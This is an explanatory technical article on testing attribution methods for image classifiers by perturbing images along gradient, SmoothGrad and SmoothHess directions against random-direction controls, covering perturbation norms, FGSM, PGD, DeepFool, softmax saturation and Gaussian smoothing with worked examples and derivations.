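# Attacking image classifiers along attribution directions, with random directions as the control

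## From an attribution to an attack

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. For a given classifier and image, an attribution method scores every pixel, or every pair of pixels, by how much it affects the classifier's output. Researchers use these scores to explain individual predictions. The scores are hard to check because nobody knows independently how much each pixel matters to a network with millions of parameters.

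One way to check an attribution is to move the image along it. If the attribution is right about which pixels matter, this should change the prediction more often than moving the image equally far in a random direction. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for several attributions in *SmoothHess*, and random perturbations changed far fewer predictions than any of them. We still have to ask what such a result shows about the classifier or the attribution.

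An attack deliberately alters an image so that a classifier changes its answer, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Other researchers attack the attribution itself, altering an image so that the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same. Torop and colleagues mention attacks on explanations among the field's known problems, but in their own experiment they attack the prediction, using the attribution as the direction in which to alter the image.

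### What the classifier computes

The input to the network is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels with one brightness value each, so the list has 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A photograph from ImageNet, the large benchmark with a thousand classes, has 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. A list of d numbers is a vector x, a point in d-dimensional space, and each coordinate usually lies between 0 and 1. In much of the literature, "pixel" means one of the d numbers, so a colour pixel counts as three.

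From x the network computes one score per class, s₁, s₂ and so on. These raw scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The softmax preserves the order of the classes, so logits and probabilities give the same prediction, but their derivatives differ. Suppose the two largest logits are 5 and 3 and a perturbation lowers every logit by 1. The top logit falls, but the probabilities do not change, because they depend only on differences between logits. Lowering a class's probability therefore always means lowering its logit relative to that of at least one other class.

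That makes the probability a natural target, and Torop and colleagues attacked the softmax probability of the predicted class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead maximised the logit, because they wanted to generate an image typical of a class and a probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) allows either quantity in its definition of an attribution, so "gradients" in two papers may be derivatives of different quantities.

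The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. A perturbation changes the prediction only if it moves the image across that boundary. Cutting the probability of the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.60 is not enough, because that class still has the highest score.

### The gradient and the Hessian as attributions

Simonyan and colleagues introduced their attribution with the simplest case, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, s(x) = w·x + b. The weight wᵢ is the change in the score per unit of change in pixel i, so the weights are the attribution. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but a weighted sum approximates it well very close to a given image x₀. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel at x₀. This vector of d derivatives is called the input gradient.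 One backward pass through the network computes it, and a picture of it is called a saliency map.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the gradient's magnitude as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. An attack could change exactly those pixels, but they used them to locate objects, since they expected such pixels to lie on the object. They entered a method based on saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where it reached 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%, with a network that had never been trained on object positions. The gradient therefore carries some information about where the object is. How much is a subjective judgement, and *SmoothGrad* (2017), which proposed a less noisy variant, described the match with regions a person would pick out as "rough at best". An attack tests the attribution against the network's own behaviour,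 so no person has to say where the important pixels ought to be.

A saliency map, however, contains less information than the attribution vector behind it. To draw their map, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept only the largest of the three colour channels at each position. An attack needs all d numbers with their signs, which determine whether to raise or lower each colour value. Some popular attribution methods never produce these numbers. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, produces a coarse heatmap on the grid of an inner layer and keeps only positive contributions. One can stretch this heatmap over the image for display, but it doesn't give a direction in which to change the image's 3,072 colour values.

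The gradient measures the effect of each pixel separately. The Hessian measures how pairs of pixels interact. It is the d × d matrix whose entry (i, j) is the second derivative of the output with respect to pixels i and j, or how fast the effect of pixel i changes as pixel j changes. Take the output f = 5x₁x₂ at the point where both inputs are 0. Both first derivatives are zero there, so a saliency map gives both inputs a score of zero, and changing either one alone leaves f at 0. But changing both by 0.2 raises f to 0.2. The Hessian entry for the pair is 5, and Torop and colleagues use entries of this kind to measure pairwise interaction. The Hessian is large, with about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph. The logits of many common networks are also piecewise linear functions of the image, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere, but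 smoothing the classifier gets around this problem.

### Direction and size

A perturbation δ is a vector of d numbers added to the image x, giving x + δ. Writing it as δ = ε·u separates its direction, given by the vector u of length 1, from its size, given by the number ε. Torop and colleagues built their gradient attack by dividing the gradient by its length, multiplying by ε and subtracting the result from the image. For the control, they scaled random vectors to the same length ε.

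"Length" needs a definition, and the usual ones are the Lp norms. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for attack-resistant classifiers, calls perturbations bounded in this way the most widely studied kind, and most works use one of two norms:

- The L2 norm is ordinary distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. A limit of ε in this norm means that no pixel value may move by more than ε.

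An L2 size is hard to picture because it combines the changes to thousands of numbers. If a perturbation of L2 size ε were spread evenly over d numbers, each would change by ε/√d, which is easier to picture. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, express sizes for images as the square of this quantity, the mean squared change ε²/d. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a "level" is one of the 255 steps of an ordinary 8-bit image.

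| Image | d | √d | Change per number when L2 = 1 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 28 | 0.036, or 9.1 levels |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.018, or 4.6 levels |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 0.0026, or 0.7 levels |

On a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation with L2 = 1 can shift every colour value by fewer than five levels, which is hard to see. A perturbation of the same size can also change 100 values by about 25 levels each, or move a single value from one end of the scale to the other. Torop and colleagues used sizes from 0.1 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 1.75 on MNIST. On a 0-to-1 scale, their smallest CIFAR-10 attack would change each value by less than half a level if spread evenly.

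A perturbation with a small L∞ size can still be large in L2. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) includes CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand L∞ perturbations of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 norm of 1.74, which is above the range Torop and colleagues used for that dataset. Perturbation sizes also depend on the pixel scale. Many pipelines rescale pixel values before the network receives them, and if the rescaling divides by 0.25, an ε of 1 measured afterwards is an ε of 0.25 on the original scale.

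Every perturbation is scaled to the same size ε so that only the direction differs. Otherwise, a long step in a poor direction could beat a short step in a good one, and with no limit an attacker could replace the image entirely. Attributions also vary in length for reasons that have little to do with how good their directions are. With two classes, the gradient of the softmax probability p is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If raw gradients were added to images, this factor alone would make the steps about 25 times shorter on the confident predictions.

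The natural control is a random perturbation of the same size, since it uses no information from the attribution. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes random noise of the correct norm in its checklist for evaluating defences. It recommends 10,000 or more random draws per image and checking that they succeed less often than attacks with full access to the network. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the full-access attack.

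Comparing the attack with its control at a single value of ε is not enough. At a tiny ε no direction changes any predictions, and at a huge one nearly every direction may, so the gap between attack and control depends on ε. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack may do well at one ε and poorly at another, and Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences could depend on ε. The remedy in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) is to report a curve showing the share of images still classified correctly as the allowed size grows. One can also fix the outcome and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Torop and colleagues fixed the size and reported results at five values of ε for each dataset.

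### Changed predictions and wrong ones

Torop and colleagues scored their attacks by post-attack agreement, the share of images whose predicted class is the same before and after the perturbation. A lower share means a stronger attack. They call this measure "post-hoc accuracy", which could mislead readers because the formula doesn't use the true label. Their networks classified about 98% of test images correctly on MNIST, 88% on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format) and 90% on CIFAR-10, but agreement with no perturbation is 100% on all three.

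Attack success rate is sometimes the complement of agreement, but its definition varies between papers. Dong and colleagues measure the share of initially correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole dataset, and on the natural reading of their formula, an image that was already misclassified before the attack counts as a success.

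Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images, and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90. Of the ten images it already misclassified, four keep their wrong class, four move to a different wrong class and two move to the correct one. Agreement is 49%, so the attack has changed 51% of predictions. The success rate is 50% by Dong and colleagues' definition and 53% by Cinà and colleagues'. The two images that the attack corrected count as successes in the agreement score but as failures under Cinà and colleagues' definition. Such cases will occur because the attack lowers the probability of the predicted class regardless of whether that class was right.

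Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example, which underlie the formulas. The definitions compare the prediction on the perturbed image with the prediction on the original ("prediction change"), the true label of the original ("corrupted instance"), or the true label of the perturbed image ("error region"). They coincide if the classifier was right about the original and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider both conditions close enough to true for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. Diochnos and colleagues preferred the error-region definition and showed, on a simple learning problem, that the three can give very different answers. The error-region definition is hard to apply to photographs because perturbed images usually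 have no labels of their own, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out.

Prediction change is the right criterion for testing an attribution, because an attribution describes what moves the classifier's output and can be accurate even when that output is wrong. But someone defending a road-sign classifier would care much more about wrong answers.

The choice of images still matters when results come from several networks. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) counts success only over images classified correctly before the attack, and this set can differ between models even when they all start from the same images. For each model and dataset, it therefore runs every attack at every size on the same set. Attribution and random directions should likewise be compared on the same set of images for each model and dataset.

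## Perturbing an image along its input gradient

The simplest attribution attack subtracts a multiple of the input gradient from the image. If the attacked output were a linear function of the pixels, no other step of the same size would lower it more. A network's output is only roughly linear near an image, so the attack works well for small steps but becomes less reliable as they grow.

### The best step for a linear output

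Let f be the output to lower, such as the softmax probability of the predicted class, and let g be its input gradient at the image x. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker wants the δ of L2 size at most ε that makes g·δ as negative as possible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets the limit:

g·δ ≥ −‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ ≥ −ε‖g‖₂

The product reaches this limit only when δ points exactly opposite to g and has length ε:

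δ = −ε g / ‖g‖₂

This perturbation, the normalised-gradient attack, lowers the linear approximation by ε‖g‖₂. A perturbation of the same size at an angle θ to it lowers the approximation by ε‖g‖₂ cos θ.

Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can treat each pixel separately. Pixel i contributes gᵢδᵢ, and since |δᵢ| can be at most ε, the most negative contribution is −ε|gᵢ|. The best step is therefore δ = −ε sign(g), which moves every pixel by the full ε and lowers the approximation by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives one formula for the best direction under any Lp norm, and both steps are special cases.

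The L2-normalised gradient step changes each pixel in proportion to its attribution score, so it is the better choice for testing the scores themselves. The sign step changes every pixel with a nonzero score by the same amount, so it tests only whether the attribution has the right signs.

### A linear classifier worked through

Take an image with two pixels and a classifier with two classes, whose logits are s₁ = 3x₁ + 0.4 and s₂ = 4x₂. At x = (0.6, 0.3) the logits are 2.2 and 1.2, so class 1 leads by a margin of 1.0. The margin is

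m(x) = s₁ − s₂ = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4

and its gradient is (3, −4), which has length 5. Moving directly against the gradient lowers the margin by 5 per unit of distance, so the two classes tie at ε = 1.0/5 = 0.2. The step is (−0.12, +0.16), and at the new point (0.48, 0.46) both logits are 1.84. Any larger ε changes the class.

Other directions need longer steps. The sign attack reaches the boundary after changing both pixels by 1/7, or 0.143, an L2 distance of 0.202. Raising x₂ alone takes a step of 0.25, and lowering x₁ alone takes 0.33. A step along (4, 3), at right angles to the gradient, never reaches the boundary.

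The distance to a linear boundary equals the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this to many classes by computing the distance for every rival class and taking the smallest. The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up. For example, a rival that trails by 1.0 with a margin gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away, while one that trails by 1.5 with a gradient of length 5 is 0.3 away.

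The sign step came first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, a step of ε = 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. These perturbations were large, though, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, four times the largest size Torop and colleagues used on MNIST. The L2 version followed soon after, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2".

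### Which output to attack

The gradient's direction depends on which output is differentiated. In the example, the logit s₁ has gradient (3, 0), so an attack on that logit lowers x₁ alone and needs ε = 0.33. An attack on the margin needs ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.25, only the margin attack succeeds, even though each gradient is correct for its own output. The logit attack needs a larger ε because it doesn't change the pixel that would raise the rival class's score.

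The softmax probability does take the rivals into account. For a predicted class c, its gradient is

∇p_c = p_c Σⱼ pⱼ (∇s_c − ∇sⱼ), summed over the other classes j.

This is a sum of margin gradients, weighted more heavily for more probable rivals. With two classes, it points the same way as the margin gradient.

Most published attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is usually the true label. The gradient of this loss is −∇p_y / p_y. If y is also the predicted class, a normalised step that raises the loss is the same as one that lowers the predicted class's probability. If the classifier was already wrong about the image, raising the loss lowers the probability of a class it didn't predict, and the prediction may well stay the same. A test that counts changed predictions should therefore attack the predicted class.

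A third option is the margin over the runner-up, s_c − maxⱼ sⱼ, which depends on only one rival class at a time and is zero exactly at the decision boundary. The choice can matter a lot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared seven attack objectives on 1,000 random cases and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three.

### When the softmax saturates

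Normalising would fully correct for the small gradient of a confident softmax if computers used exact numbers, but they round. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain the problem with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

−(1 − p_y) ∇s_y + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇sᵢ, summed over the other classes i.

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. In single precision, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the logit for y exceeds the others by about 17. The first term then becomes zero while the tiny terms for the other classes may remain nonzero, so the computed gradient points in the wrong direction. With a still larger lead, those terms also become zero, and the gradient cannot be normalised.

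A network in this state isn't necessarily harder to fool. Multiplying all its logits by 100 makes every lead 100 times larger but doesn't move its decision boundaries. Croce and Hein divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 network with this problem by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and a 100-step attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack much more effective.

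Ordinary networks also saturate. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many images on which attacks failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They tried dividing the logits by a constant and computing the loss for a different class, and stepping towards the second most likely class generally worked best. For one network trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adding this remedy to a one-step sign attack with ε = 4/255 cut accuracy from 19.8% to 3.4%. Part of the drop comes from having a second attempt, since they applied the remedy to the images that had survived the first attack.

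Margins avoid the softmax, but their gradients still scale with the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. Under the fixed-step attack that most often did best, average accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and about 50.4% with either the plain margin or the ratio. The ratio failed less badly on individual networks. For networks trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

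An experiment that attacks softmax probabilities should therefore check how many images have a gradient of zero or nearly zero. A failed attack on such an image may be a rounding error and is weak evidence about the attribution. (Some defences hide gradients deliberately, which causes similar trouble.)

### Where a single step falls short

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the logits are linear in the pixels. The image space therefore divides into regions with flat sides, and the gradient of a logit is constant inside each region and jumps at its edges. Roth and colleagues note that the linear approximation is exact if the perturbed image stays in the same region as the original.

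Attacks of normal size move the image out of that region. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that a sign step with ε = 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units on or off. It also changed which input was the largest, and was therefore passed on, in 20.6% of the max-pooling units.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method for finding every linear piece of a network's function along the straight line between two images. Between test images and their FGSM versions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found many pieces where Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation would predict one. For one group of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction.

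Crossing many pieces matters because the gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur think this refutes the linear explanation. It certainly counts against the idea that the first gradient describes the whole path. But a few images with very small starting gradients can inflate an average of relative errors, and one-step attacks would probably not succeed as often as they do if the first gradient were useless.

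A longer step doesn't solve the problem. The 2018 survey cites an ImageNet experiment in which FGSM caused error rates of 63–69% at step sizes from 2 to 32 levels per colour value.

### Recomputing the gradient along the way

The usual answer is to take several short steps and compute a new gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. It works as follows:

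1. Start at the image x, or at a random point within distance ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move a distance α, smaller than ε, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This is the normalised gradient for L2 and its sign for L∞.
4. If the total perturbation now exceeds ε, bring it back within the limit. For L2 this means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε, and for L∞ it means cutting each pixel's change to at most ε. Then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
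5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·uₜ), where uₜ is the direction from step 3 and Π applies the corrections in step 4. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starting points and keep the best result.

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) gives recent figures for ImageNet networks. The table shows the share of images each attack made the network misclassify, with an L2 limit of 1.0.

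| Network | One step | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| WideResNet-101 | 73.2% | 92.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B | 40.4% | 55.0% | 86.6% |

One step fools the first three networks on most images. It fools ViT-B on fewer than half, and doubling the step size to 2.0 raises the share only to 46.1%. Taking twenty steps at the original size more than doubles the share.

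One short step can be enough to fool an undefended network. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD step by step on small Fashion-MNIST networks, with ε = 0.1 in L∞ and steps a quarter of that size. The undefended network typically failed right after the first step, although the random starting point may have contributed. Durgule also measured the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 in one network trained to resist attacks and 0.20 in another, which was more robust. The more robust network's gradient had therefore turned most of the way to a right angle.

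DeepFool also recomputes the gradient, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It applies the distance formula, steps to the estimated boundary and repeats until the prediction changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's. Their comparison favours DeepFool because they measured size in L2, which FGSM's sign step isn't designed for. They also used a single ε for all images with FGSM, while DeepFool found a separate size for each image.

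Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, since 100,000 random starts on the same image all ended at similar loss values. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). But Croce and Hein showed that it can fail because of its fixed step size or its cross-entropy loss. Their alternative, AutoAttack, combines two PGD variants, which adjust their own step size, and two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published defences, and in all but two cases accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

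*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scores an attack by how close it comes to the smallest perturbation that would work, given a fixed number of calls to the network. That smallest perturbation is unknown, so the benchmark uses the smallest one that any of 102 attack implementations found. On CIFAR-10, the one-step L2 attack scored 37.9 out of 100 and the best attack scored 92.9. For L∞ the scores were 62.9 and 97.6. Four of the five networks had defences, so the gap is probably smaller on undefended networks. Nearly all the top attacks normalised the gradient in some way, and none of those ranked first used a fixed step size.

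The normalised-gradient attack is thus far from the strongest attack known, but PGD would be a poor replacement for it in a test of attributions. Twenty steps of PGD use gradients taken at twenty different images, so the total perturbation is no longer the attribution of the original image. It may not even resemble that attribution. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient, and the resemblance weakened as the perturbations grew.

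If PGD succeeds where a single step fails, the gradient may still accurately describe the classifier very close to the image. The single step measures how far from the image the gradient remains useful, and smoothing the classifier first may extend this distance. A failed single step is not evidence that the network is robust, because a better attack of the same size may still succeed.

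## Smoothing the classifier before taking derivatives

The gradient at an image can be a poor approximation of the classifier's slope a short distance away, so researchers often differentiate a smooth surrogate instead. This is a function that stays close to the classifier but whose slope changes gradually. An attacker uses the surrogate only to choose the perturbation, then tests that perturbation on the original classifier.

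### Derivatives that hold only at a point

A network contains thousands of kinks like the one at x = 0 in a ReLU unit, max(0, x), and the slope near a kink can be misleading. At x = −0.01 the slope is 0, which suggests that x doesn't matter, yet raising x by 1 raises the output by 0.99.

*SmoothGrad* plots the derivatives for one pixel along the straight line between an ImageNet photograph and a copy with a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01). The two ends look identical to a person, and the network classifies every image on the line correctly. The pixel's red, green and blue derivatives nevertheless fluctuate strongly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. Much of a saliency map may therefore be meaningless local variation, but *SmoothGrad* leaves open the possibility that the scattered pixels in the map are central to the network's decision.

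The Hessian has a worse problem, because for a logit of a ReLU network it is zero inside every linear piece. The second derivatives don't exist on the edges between pieces, but a real image almost never lies on an edge. A ReLU network could approximate 5x₁x₂ closely with many small linear pieces, and the Hessian entry for the pair would still be 0 instead of 5.

The softmax does add curvature. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, give the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss for a ReLU network as

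H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ,

where p is the vector of class probabilities and the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. Everything in this formula comes from first derivatives at one point, so it contains no information about how the logits' gradients change in the next linear piece. It also has rank at most one less than the number of classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, the loss therefore curves along at most nine directions out of 3,072. The same limits apply to the Hessian of a softmax probability.

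### Replacing the ReLUs

One remedy is to round off the kinks inside the network. SoftPlus is a smooth function that closely follows ReLU:

s_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of SoftPlus rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z passes through zero, and a larger β makes the rise sharper. SoftPlus exceeds ReLU most at z = 0, by log(2)/β, or 0.069 when β = 10. As β grows, the modified network and its gradient approach the originals.

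Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus requires no retraining. One backward pass through the modified network gives a gradient, and the Hessian can now be nonzero. SoftPlus therefore needs little compute, and it was a common choice for Hessian-based attributions before SmoothHess.

The drawback is that β sets the amount of smoothing in units of each neuron's input rather than distance between images. If one first-layer neuron has a weight vector of length 10 and another has one of length 1, the first neuron's input can change ten times as fast when the image moves, so SoftPlus smooths its kink over a tenth of the distance. SoftPlus also lies above ReLU everywhere, so each layer passes slightly raised values to the next. No single β therefore corresponds to "the network's average behaviour within distance 0.5 of this image".

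Torop and colleagues recount an earlier proof that, for a single neuron without a bias term, SoftPlus amounts to a Gaussian-like smoothing of the gradient. The proof doesn't extend to networks with several neurons and layers. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) used input Hessians to identify groups of interacting pixels in ImageNet classifiers. They found that SoftPlus introduced noisy interaction patterns and chose a different smooth replacement for ReLU.

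### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

The alternative leaves the network alone and smooths its output. Let f be the output of interest and δ a vector of Gaussian noise, with an independent draw of standard deviation σ for every pixel. The smoothed function is the average output over noisy copies of the image:

h(x) = E[f(x + δ)] = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz

Here E is the average over the noise, and q is the Gaussian density. This operation is a convolution that averages the classifier's outputs over neighbouring points in the space of all images. It resembles the Gaussian blur in photo editors, but it doesn't blur the picture.

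The weight of each neighbouring image depends only on its distance from x, so the user knows exactly what the surrogate averages over. One can also smooth more in some directions than in others by replacing the noise covariance σ²I with another covariance matrix Σ. Torop and colleagues describe this option, but in their experiments they smoothed equally in all directions.

For the single ReLU, the smoothed slope at x is the share of noisy copies of x that are above zero. With σ = 0.1, the slope at x = −0.01 is 0.46 instead of 0, and it changes only slightly if x moves to +0.01.

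The gradient of h is easy to find. Moving the image by a small step moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the change in the average output is the average of the changes:

∇h(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)]

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, the average input gradient over noisy copies. Wang and colleagues proved the equality for networks in general. SmoothGrad began as a way to make saliency maps look cleaner, but it is also the exact gradient of a definite function, which makes it a natural direction for an attack. To estimate it, draw n noise vectors and average the gradients:

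ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + δᵢ)

This takes n backward passes. *SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and notes little visible change beyond 50 samples. Both figures come from looking at the maps. An attack may need different settings because it uses every number in the vector, including those too small to see.

Smoothing also limits how fast the gradient can change. Wang and colleagues showed that if |f| never exceeds F, the gradient of h changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance. For a softmax probability with σ = 0.1, the limit is 200, which is loose, but the raw gradient has no limit because it jumps. Doubling σ cuts the limit to a quarter.

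With too much noise, the average includes images that look nothing like the original, and some with pixel values outside the valid range. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, with value 0, so about half of the noise draws push each of them below that range, whatever σ is. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes to such out-of-range samples part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps, and puts the proportion as high as 12.62%.

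### A Hessian from gradients alone

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Averaging Hessians the same way to get a smoothed Hessian gives exactly zero for a logit of a ReLU network, because with probability 1 every noisy copy falls inside a linear piece, where the Hessian is zero.

Yet h is curved. In the ReLU example, its slope rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. All of this curvature comes from the jumps in the gradient at the edges, which random samples never hit. We can exchange the average and the derivative when computing the first derivative because f is continuous, but the discontinuity of ∇f prevents us from doing the same for the second.

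The way out is to differentiate the noise density instead of the network. Start from SmoothGrad, written as an integral:

∇h(x) = ∫ ∇f(z) q(z − x) dz

On the right, x appears only inside q. The derivative of the Gaussian density with respect to x is

∇ₓ q(z − x) = ((z − x)/σ²) q(z − x).

Differentiating the integral once more therefore needs no second derivative of f. Writing z − x as δ gives

∇²h(x) = (1/σ²) E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ].

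The outer product δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry (i, j) is the noise in pixel i times the derivative with respect to pixel j. SmoothHess is the average of these matrices over δ, divided by σ².

Identities that replace a derivative with multiplication by Gaussian noise go back to Stein's lemma, whose basic form is E[∇g(x + δ)] = (1/σ²) E[δ g(x + δ)] for a scalar function g. An earlier second-order version equated the average outer product with the average Hessian, but it required a continuously differentiable function, which rules out ReLU networks. Torop and colleagues proved that for any Lipschitz function (one whose slope has an upper limit), the same average equals the Hessian of the smoothed function. This covers logits, inner neurons and softmax probabilities. For a softmax probability, averaging ordinary Hessians would give a nonzero result but miss the contribution of jumps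 in the gradient.

The noise averages zero and has variance σ² in each pixel, so entry (i, j) of the formula is the slope of a regression line. It measures how much the derivative for pixel j tends to rise per unit of noise in pixel i. In the earlier example, f = 5x₁x₂ at the origin, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 5x₁, which equals 5δ₁ in a noisy copy. The average of δ₁ × 5δ₁ is 5σ², and dividing by σ² gives 5, the correct interaction at every noise level.

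The formula also works for the ReLU at x = 0, where the ordinary second derivative doesn't exist. Half of the noise draws δ are negative and contribute nothing, because the slope there is 0. Each positive draw contributes δ, because the slope there is 1. The average over all draws is 0.399σ, and dividing by σ² gives the second derivative of the smoothed function, 0.399/σ, or about 4 when σ = 0.1. It grows as σ shrinks because less smoothing leaves a sharper bend.

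Someone who can see the network's outputs but not its gradients can still estimate the same matrix. Wang and colleagues used the version in which both derivatives fall on the density:

∇²h(x) = (1/σ⁴) E[(δδᵀ − σ²I) f(x + δ)]

Each query then returns one number instead of d derivatives.

### Computing the estimate

Torop and colleagues estimate SmoothHess and SmoothGrad together:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of samples n.
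2. Draw noise vectors δ₁, …, δₙ and add each to the image.
3. Run a backward pass for each noisy copy to get its gradient gᵢ = ∇f(x + δᵢ).
4. Average the gradients. This is the SmoothGrad estimate.
5. Form the outer product δᵢgᵢᵀ for each copy, average these matrices and divide by σ². Call the result Ĥ°.
6. Average Ĥ° with its transpose: Ĥ = ½(Ĥ° + Ĥ°ᵀ).

Step 6 is necessary because a true Hessian is symmetric, while an average of finitely many outer products usually isn't. The paper's equations include the factor of one half, but the last line of the printed pseudocode adds the transpose without halving the sum. The pseudocode therefore returns twice the Hessian, so the interaction in 5x₁x₂ would come out as 10 instead of 5, and an attack that combines gradient and Hessian would give curvature double its proper weight. The pseudocode also stores samples as rows but transposes the wrong factor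 in the outer product, so the matrix would have the wrong shape.

Using each noise vector twice, once as δ and once as −δ, can make the estimate converge with fewer samples. For example, where the network is linear, the true value is zero, but a single draw still adds δgᵀ/σ² to the sum. These terms average out slowly, and their typical size grows as 1/σ, so estimation is hardest at small noise levels. Using both δ and −δ makes these terms cancel exactly.

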